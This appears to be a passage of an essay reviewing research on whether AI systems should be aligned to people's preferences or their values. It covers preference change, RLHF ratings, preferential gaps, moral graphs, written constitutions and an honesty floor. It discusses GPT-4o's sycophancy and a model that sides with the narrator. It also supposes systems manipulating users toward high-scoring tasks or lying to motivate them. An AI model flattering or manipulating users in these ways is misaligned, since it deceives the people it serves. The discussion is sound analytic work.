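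Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that the main thing to control is how people's preferences change. They argue that AI systems can't avoid affecting what people come to want, so designers should set conditions on how this happens. For example, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should be epistemically grounded and not result from manipulation.

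The endorsement condition resembles Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, but it isn't enough by itself. If gossip changes the cellist's tastes, it may also change what she thinks of those tastes, and she may then endorse them. The knowledge and manipulation conditions are meant to exclude such cases. To apply them, designers need a standard for good influence that doesn't come from the preferences they are trying to assess.

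### Would better questions solve the problem?

A developer of these systems might reply that clicks and hasty ratings are just poor evidence, and that companies can get better evidence by asking users. Many platforms already survey users about individual posts and let them press a "show less" button. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using such surveys in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a platform. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets in their study by whether each user had said they wanted to see them. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's own.

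That is real evidence for asking people, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, and the feed included fewer tweets from political opponents. People might value such a feed, or they might say on another occasion that they value an open mind. A variant that broke ties between tweets in favor of the less hostile one reduced hostility much more, without showing people more of their own side, but the researchers had to choose that aim themselves. They also had only about 20 tweets per person to rank. With more to choose from, a real platform might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

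The wording of a question can also change the answer, as can the order of questions in a survey. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are identical. Surveys can still be useful, but a company that tests several wordings and keeps the one with the most flattering results will learn little about its users.

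The ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic were stated preferences, since users pressed a button to say that an answer was good. So engineers can't solve the problem simply by asking people instead of watching what they do. It also matters when they ask and what the person is able to judge. Someone can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant to read, but may need weeks to find out whether it was good advice.

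Delayed feedback should help with this. OpenAI concluded that it had overemphasized short-term feedback and underestimated longer-term patterns in what users prefer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*. The two-selves model gives some support to this diagnosis. In that model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app tomorrow, so return visits are better evidence of benefit than session length. But they are coarse evidence, because the user comes back whether she gains 20 from a session or only 1.

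A company that waits for later reports also gets fewer of them, and it can't easily tell which of a month's conversations made someone more satisfied. Waiting doesn't solve the problem of changing tastes either. If the cellist spent 100 evenings on gossip and the company then asked how she liked them, she would judge them by the tastes they had given her, and might well press the thumbs-up.

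## Can AI systems learn what people value instead of what they prefer?

A system that has given the cellist a taste for gossip can get a thumbs-up from her without doing her any good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem in cases like this goes deeper than badly timed questions. They argue that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, and build them differently as circumstances change, so preferences are the wrong target for an AI system. They call the view they reject *preferentism*.

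A preference ranks one thing above another without giving the reason, and the reason matters when a system has to guess about something new. Suppose the cellist prefers a Bach suite to an arrangement of a film theme. She might enjoy the difficulty of the Bach, or she might play it because her grandmother did. Her ranking is the same either way, but a very difficult modern étude would suit her only in the first case. Philosophers call concepts such as beauty, honesty and health *thick* because they describe a thing as well as evaluating it. "Better" is a thin concept because it evaluates without describing, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a reward function is just as thin as the preferences it represents.

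An engineer could try to enrich the reward function by scoring each piece for beauty, difficulty and family associations, and adding up the weighted scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a good deal of merit in this, but point out that some values are hard to treat as features. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, a system has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought her closer to it. Weighting the scores also makes sense only if every value trades off against every other at some definite rate.

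### When neither option is better

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that assumption. They mention a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose a woman has thought about this choice for months and doesn't prefer either option. She might be indifferent, in which case both options should get the same number.

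We can test this with a small improvement. If someone offers her an extra £200 a year to stay, she will obviously prefer staying with the £200 to staying without it. But the money probably won't settle whether she should emigrate. If staying and leaving were exactly as good as each other, it would have to, because

u(stay with £200) > u(stay) = u(leave).

So she is not indifferent, and no utility function fits her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*.

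We can still describe her with numbers, but we need more than one per option. Suppose staying scores 8 out of 10 for freedom and 2 for security, while leaving scores 1 and 7. She is sure that freedom deserves between 30% and 60% of the weight but can't be more exact. At 30%, leaving scores higher, at 5.2 to 3.8, and at 60%, staying does, at 5.6 to 3.4. The £200 might raise the security of staying from 2 to 2.1, which changes neither result. A good job offer that raised that security score to 6 would make staying better at every weight in her range, so she would prefer to stay.

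A sceptic could say that she does have an exact ranking and just doesn't know what it is. The small improvement can't rule this out, since £200 wouldn't resolve mere uncertainty either. More information about the other country might resolve it, but might not help if her ranking has a real gap.

Some decision theorists argue that gaps are irrational because they let other people exploit us. Suppose the woman starts with the offer of staying with £200. She swaps it for emigrating, since she doesn't prefer what she has. Then she swaps emigrating for staying without the £200, for the same reason, and ends up £200 worse off than when she started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, which would rule out the second swap.

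This answer seems good enough, and it matters for how systems are designed. A system that gives each outcome a single number will treat either staying or leaving as better for her, and it may steer her toward that option before she has formed a view.

### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that everyone the system affects should have a say in these norms. On their view, a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. It should not assume it knows what a user wants. When her options are hard to compare, it should help her understand them without trying to pick the best one. It should recognise that her values can take priority over her immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating them. It should also respect other people, which will sometimes mean refusing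 to help.

They think engineers already do something like this but describe it badly. In RLHF, companies often ask raters how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is harmful. A rater who answers is judging how good the answer is of its kind, and may not be reporting anything she wants for herself. On this view, her ratings are evidence about a standard. Most users, by contrast, might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted short stories, but that is little evidence about whether a chatbot *should* write them, since the copyright holders could reasonably object.

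The ideal is less clear when the cellist asks her assistant for another video. Her values can take priority over her request, but the assistant should also respect her autonomy. It might remind her that she had planned to practise and then play the video anyway. People who agree on the ideal could still disagree about whether the reminder is considerate or annoying.

Norms for each role also don't remove the incentive to manipulate people. Suppose a system can earn 9 points for summarising an article and 5 for helping with difficult research. If it tries to maximise its total points over time, it has a reason to persuade users to ask for summaries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the system should have preferences within each task but none between tasks, though they admit it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

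In their proposal, values are evaluative judgements that give people reasons, which is closer to Scheffler's account of valuing than to Perry's or Lewis's. The proposal would fail if raters were satisfied with an assistant but the people it served thought it was a bad one once they understood what it was doing.

### What 94 papers mean by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how common preferentism is. They started from four heavily cited papers about training language models and other systems on human feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite those papers, sorted them by number of citations, and kept 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. The table gives their main results.

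| What the papers did | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Neither defined nor described values | 79% |
| Treated values as measurable | 90% |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Based values on principles | 9% |
| Used utility maximisation | 87% |
| Didn't say which group's values they meant | 91% |
| Treated values as unchanging | 53% |
| Described values in a "thick" way, tied to a social setting | 3% |

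Some of these results are unsurprising given how Smart and colleagues chose their sample. Papers that cite the founding work on human feedback will tend to use human feedback, and Smart and colleagues concede that utility maximisation is built into that method. A broader sample might include more researchers who start from laws or moral principles.

The readers also disagreed fairly often. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of about 85%, but their rates for individual questions average about 70%. Agreement was 89% on whether a paper treats values as measurable, 75% on whether it defines them, and only 51% on whether it treats them as unchanging. So the finding that most papers don't define values is reasonably reliable, but the 53% figure is not.

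Researchers can use preferences as a stand-in for values without believing that the two are the same. Most of these methods align a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, not to human values more broadly. In one of the four starting papers, Long Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own procedure, for which the group was mostly the paid labellers and the researchers.

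McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers found by a different method. They also describe the literature's definitions of value alignment, where papers give one, as varied and often shallow. But they searched for papers that try to define value alignment, so their review can't show how many papers don't.

### Can the defender of preferences reply?

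Defenders of preferences can reply that the critics' objections apply only to a narrow kind of preference. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes that machines should aim only at realising human preferences, but Russell means preferences about whole futures. He imagines showing someone two films of lives she might lead, detailed enough to be like living them, and asking which life she prefers. Her answer could reflect everything she cares about, including other people and what sort of person she becomes. The cellist might well prefer the life with more music in it, though she picks videos four nights out of five. Russell also wants the machine to remain uncertain about people's preferences and to treat behaviour only as evidence of them.

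This is a good answer to the complaint that preferences leave out values. It helps less with the woman deciding whether to emigrate, who could watch both films and still be unable to rank them. Since nobody can watch such films, a machine has to learn from ordinary choices and remarks. To identify which of these reflect the larger preference, it needs the kind of normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

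Another defence is to idealise what people want. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, which applies something like the informed-desire theory to all of humanity. Roughly, an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up closer together. It should rely on these wishes only where they agree with each other.

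Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that it is unclear how a machine would do this. They also think it treats people as black boxes whose wishes the machine simulates, which would make its conclusions hard to check. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that idealising works when someone is only finding out what she already likes, but that some experiences change what she cares about. The cellist may come to want one sort of life if she has children and another if she joins an orchestra, and she could be fully informed in either case.

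The best reason for sticking with preferences may be political. If an AI system serves what people value instead of what they ask for, someone, usually the designers, has to decide what they value. An assistant that refused to play a video because it had concluded that a user really valued playing the cello would be intolerable, even if its conclusion were correct.

But designers who aim at preferences also make decisions of this kind. They decide whether to count clicks or ratings, and how to combine the views of raters who disagree. Designers who idealise preferences have even more discretion, because they must decide which of a person's present wishes that person would keep if they knew more. So the worry about overruling people is a reason to use methods that let people see and reject what a system has concluded about them, but it isn't clearly a reason to aim at preferences rather than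 values.

### Asking people what they attend to

Klingefjord and colleagues designed such a method, called *moral graph elicitation*. They borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them as more than a means. Suppose you are picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, and you check that it is open and quiet enough for a proper talk. Only the second criterion is a value, because only that one reflects something you care about.

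The method works as follows:

1. The participant picks a difficult request that someone might send to a chatbot. In the trial, one came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
2. An interviewer built on the language model GPT-4 asks what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant gives a slogan, the interviewer might ask what good thing the slogan protects, or about a time when she acted on it.
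3. The interviewer turns her answers into a *values card*, with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. She can edit the card until she is happy with it.
4. She reads three short stories in which someone moves from living by one card to living by another, and says whether the person became wiser. The new value should clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters.
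5. If most people who judge a change think it made the person wiser, the researchers add a link from the old value to the new one, for that kind of situation. The cards and links together make up the *moral graph*.

Klingefjord and colleagues choose the winning values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. It gives a value credit for each value that links to it, and more credit if the linking value is well supported. Suppose 30 people think that listening to the girl is wiser than quoting rules at her, and 5 people, who happened to read a different story, think that helping her find a mentor is wiser than just listening. Listening would win a simple vote count by 30 to 5. But if PageRank treats each link equally and uses its usual settings, finding a mentor ranks first with a score of about 0.47, followed by listening at 0.34 and rules at 0.18.

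This can bring good ideas to the top even if few people thought of them. In the trial, "informed autonomy" was the most common value among people who said they had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, though it fell slightly in the count of direct votes. But the same feature gives five people a good deal of power over thirty, and the algorithm has no way to distinguish five experts from a clique.

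The trial involved 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes. Almost all (97%) produced a values card, even those who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The final graph had 85 values and 100 links, and contained only one small loop in which each value appeared wiser than the one before. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. They also rated the process higher than comparable groups rated a process in which people vote on each other's written statements.

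These figures are encouraging for a process that asks people about abortion, but they measure what people thought of the process. Participants endorsed cards written for other requests about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues think this shows that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that many cards are general enough to suit almost any situation.

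The stories worry me because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce bias. A researcher could check by showing one group a story that goes from listening to finding a mentor, and another group a story that goes the other way. If most people in both groups agreed that the change was a gain in wisdom, the link between the two values would reflect GPT-4's storytelling skill rather than the participants' values.

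The method assumes, as Scheffler's account does, that valuing something partly involves paying attention to certain things and treating them as reasons. Rafael, who denies that football is worth anything, would have trouble completing the interview. The interview records only what people say. They describe past choices from memory, and their judgement that one value is wiser than another is also a stated preference, about values. The cellist could explain in detail what she listens for when she practises without having to mention the other 80 evenings.

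Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet tested a model trained on a moral graph when they published the method. Their institute, the Meaning Alignment Institute, has since released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model based on an explicit representation of values. The developers trained it on artificial conversations, partly with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. So even this model learned values partly from preferences. The method would fail if people endorsed the cards but not the answers of a model that followed them.

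### Writing values down

Companies have mostly taken the simpler approach of describing the values they want in ordinary prose. Anthropic calls its document for its Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. In the original version of Anthropic's method, a language model compares possible answers against the written principles, and Anthropic uses those comparisons to train the final model. The comparisons therefore reflect a model's interpretation of the values the company stated.

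Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a text of this kind can contain anything. Its writers needn't distinguish values from slogans or policies, or explain how the principles fit together. One public exercise in writing a constitution produced the principle that "The AI should be fun". Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot instructed to be helpful could give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas and leave the questions to her. A developer who doesn't like the result can add another principle, but can't easily predict how it will interact with the rest.

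This criticism is stronger against a short list of principles than against the longer documents that companies now write. Anthropic explains the reasons for much of what it asks in its January 2026 constitution, and says it generally favours good judgement over strict rules. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by the authority of whoever gives them, and illustrates its principles with examples. A model that has been given the reasons for being helpful can use them to decide how to respond when the student asks for the exam answers. But nobody can prove from the text how a model will apply those reasons in an unforeseen case, so that part of the objection remains.

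*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that became more consistent without becoming a better moral judge, so checking whether a model applies its principles consistently isn't enough. Researchers trained the model on moral arguments that it scored itself. Training reduced how often it changed its verdict on difficult cases when the order of the options was reversed, from 14.3% to 6.6%. But when it heard the same conflict from each side, it still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples reduced this figure to 26.8%. The experiment didn't test constitutions, but it suggests they could fail by producing a model that gives firm, well-argued verdicts and still takes the user's side.

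### Giving values a structure

Edelman and colleagues want to replace both preferences and free text with *thick models of value*. These would set rules for what can count as a value, much as a grammar sets rules for what can count as a sentence, without deciding which values people should hold. They suggest four kinds of rule:

- A value must have the right sort of content. For instance, it might have to be part of living well and not just a means to something else.
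- It must have a connection to real practice, such as a community that accepts it or a moral situation that someone has struggled with.
- It must serve some basic function, such as helping people with different interests to live together.
- It must improve on an earlier value, for example by correcting something the earlier one overlooked.

Moral graphs use the first and last of these. Edelman and colleagues also describe an assistant that, when asked for help with healthy living, would find out what the person cares about in health. She might want the energy to enjoy a long walk, and a programme for improving her blood tests wouldn't address that. Another example is a content moderator that could understand why members of a minority sometimes use a slur among themselves, and wouldn't ban them for it.

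They admit that most of this is still theoretical. Zhi-Xuan and all three inventors of the moral graph co-wrote the paper, so it develops their earlier ideas and is not independent support for them. Its account ties valuing more closely to belief and reasons, since a value has to come with some justification. This requirement excludes the addict's craving, but it may also wrongly exclude a viewer's love of a trashy television show, which the viewer couldn't justify to anyone.

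The rules also involve choices that people will dispute. A man who values being rich for its own sake might find that the system classifies wealth as "merely instrumental" and prompts him to say what he really wants. Edelman and colleagues don't want to impose one vision of the good life, but a rule about what is part of living well can't be entirely neutral about what a good life is. To fill in their models, engineers would still need interviews, observed behaviour and people's judgements about whether one value improves on another. We could call the approach a failure if different teams following the same rules produced incompatible models of the same person, or if that person didn't recognise herself in any of them.

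### Feelings as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, propose in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought Gap* (2024) that people are uncertain about their own values. They suggest that people treat the reward they feel as evidence about those values, much as they treat what they see as evidence about the world.

Suppose that before she ever played, the cellist thought there was an even chance she would value playing. If a delightful first evening is twice as likely when she values playing as when she doesn't, that evening should raise her confidence to two thirds. If she then learns that the delight came entirely from the wine, her confidence should go back to a half, because the delight was equally likely whether or not she valued playing. Similarly, an addict can discount his high because he knows that the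 drug would produce it whether or not he valued anything about it.

This is a version of the layer account, since it places a person's values beneath her feelings and allows her to be wrong about them. It explains how the cellist could rate her practice at 3 for a month and still reasonably believe that she values the cello. The month of low ratings is some evidence that she doesn't, but years of high ones may outweigh it. But the account also implies that Rafael's excitement in the pub is evidence that he values football, whatever he says.

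An AI system can't feel the cellist's delight, so it would have to rely on her ratings, her behaviour or measurements of her brain. It would also need to know which rewards to trust. Wanting and liking can occur separately, as in Berridge and Robinson's experiments, and people might be uncertain which of them is evidence of what someone values. Wine is an easy case because most people agree that it distorts our responses. It is harder to tell whether the comfort of an evening of videos is good evidence of what the cellist values or a similar distortion. The proposal would be doubtful if people's feelings kept favouring things they still rejected after learning exactly where those feelings came from.

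### A floor under preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, doubt that AI systems should follow people's values even if they could learn them. They argue that values people sincerely hold can harm their societies, and cite UNICEF's estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They also cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through personal connections. This is weaker evidence, because it measures how widespread people think the practice is, and many of them may hate it.

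Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum set of objective aims that no user's or culture's preferences could override. An AI system should try to be competent, which means solving the person's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. If it can't help within those limits, it should refuse. Beyond these aims, it should adapt. It can follow local customs and present the range of views on questions where reasonable people differ, such as how much weight to give family duty against personal ambition.

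Kazeev and Phan explain why honesty has to be a limit rather than one aim among several. Suppose the assistant could keep the cellist practising by exaggerating her talent. If the extra practice is worth 5 points and honesty is worth 3, a system that adds up points will lie to her. If honesty is a limit, no amount of practice can justify the lie, though the assistant can still choose which of her strengths to mention first. They see such a lie as the mirror image of sycophancy, since the system would deceive her for her own good instead of for her approval. They also object to coherent extrapolated volition because it would allow the lie if an idealised humanity approved of such lies.

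In practice, they don't treat the limit as absolute. They would let an assistant write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and they expect how strict the standard is to depend on what institutions will tolerate. Where a law requires a system to state something false, they say developers must comply or leave the market.

Critics can object that the floor is a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that it comes from a tradition, but reply that each part of it is judged by something other than popular opinion. This reply works well for accuracy, since the number of vaccinated children doesn't depend on what anyone believes it to be. It works less well for lawfulness, which they define as predictable, impartial rules, because a cruel law can be predictable too.

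The proposal assumes that our values are what we aspire to on reflection, which is close to Watson's idea of what a person would stand by when calm. It still relies on preferences, because part of its appeal is that people *say* they want accurate and honest AI. Kazeev and Phan offer arguments but no experiment. Their proposal could fail if a system learned to tell beneficial lies that its tests don't catch, or if its designers started treating ordinary disagreements about how to live as violations of the floor.

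Competence also depends on what the person is trying to achieve, which Kazeev and Phan leave for that person to decide. If the cellist asks for help with her evenings, the assistant has to find out whether she wants to play the Bach suite well by summer or to stop feeling guilty about the videos. It could help her with either goal without saying anything false or breaking any law.
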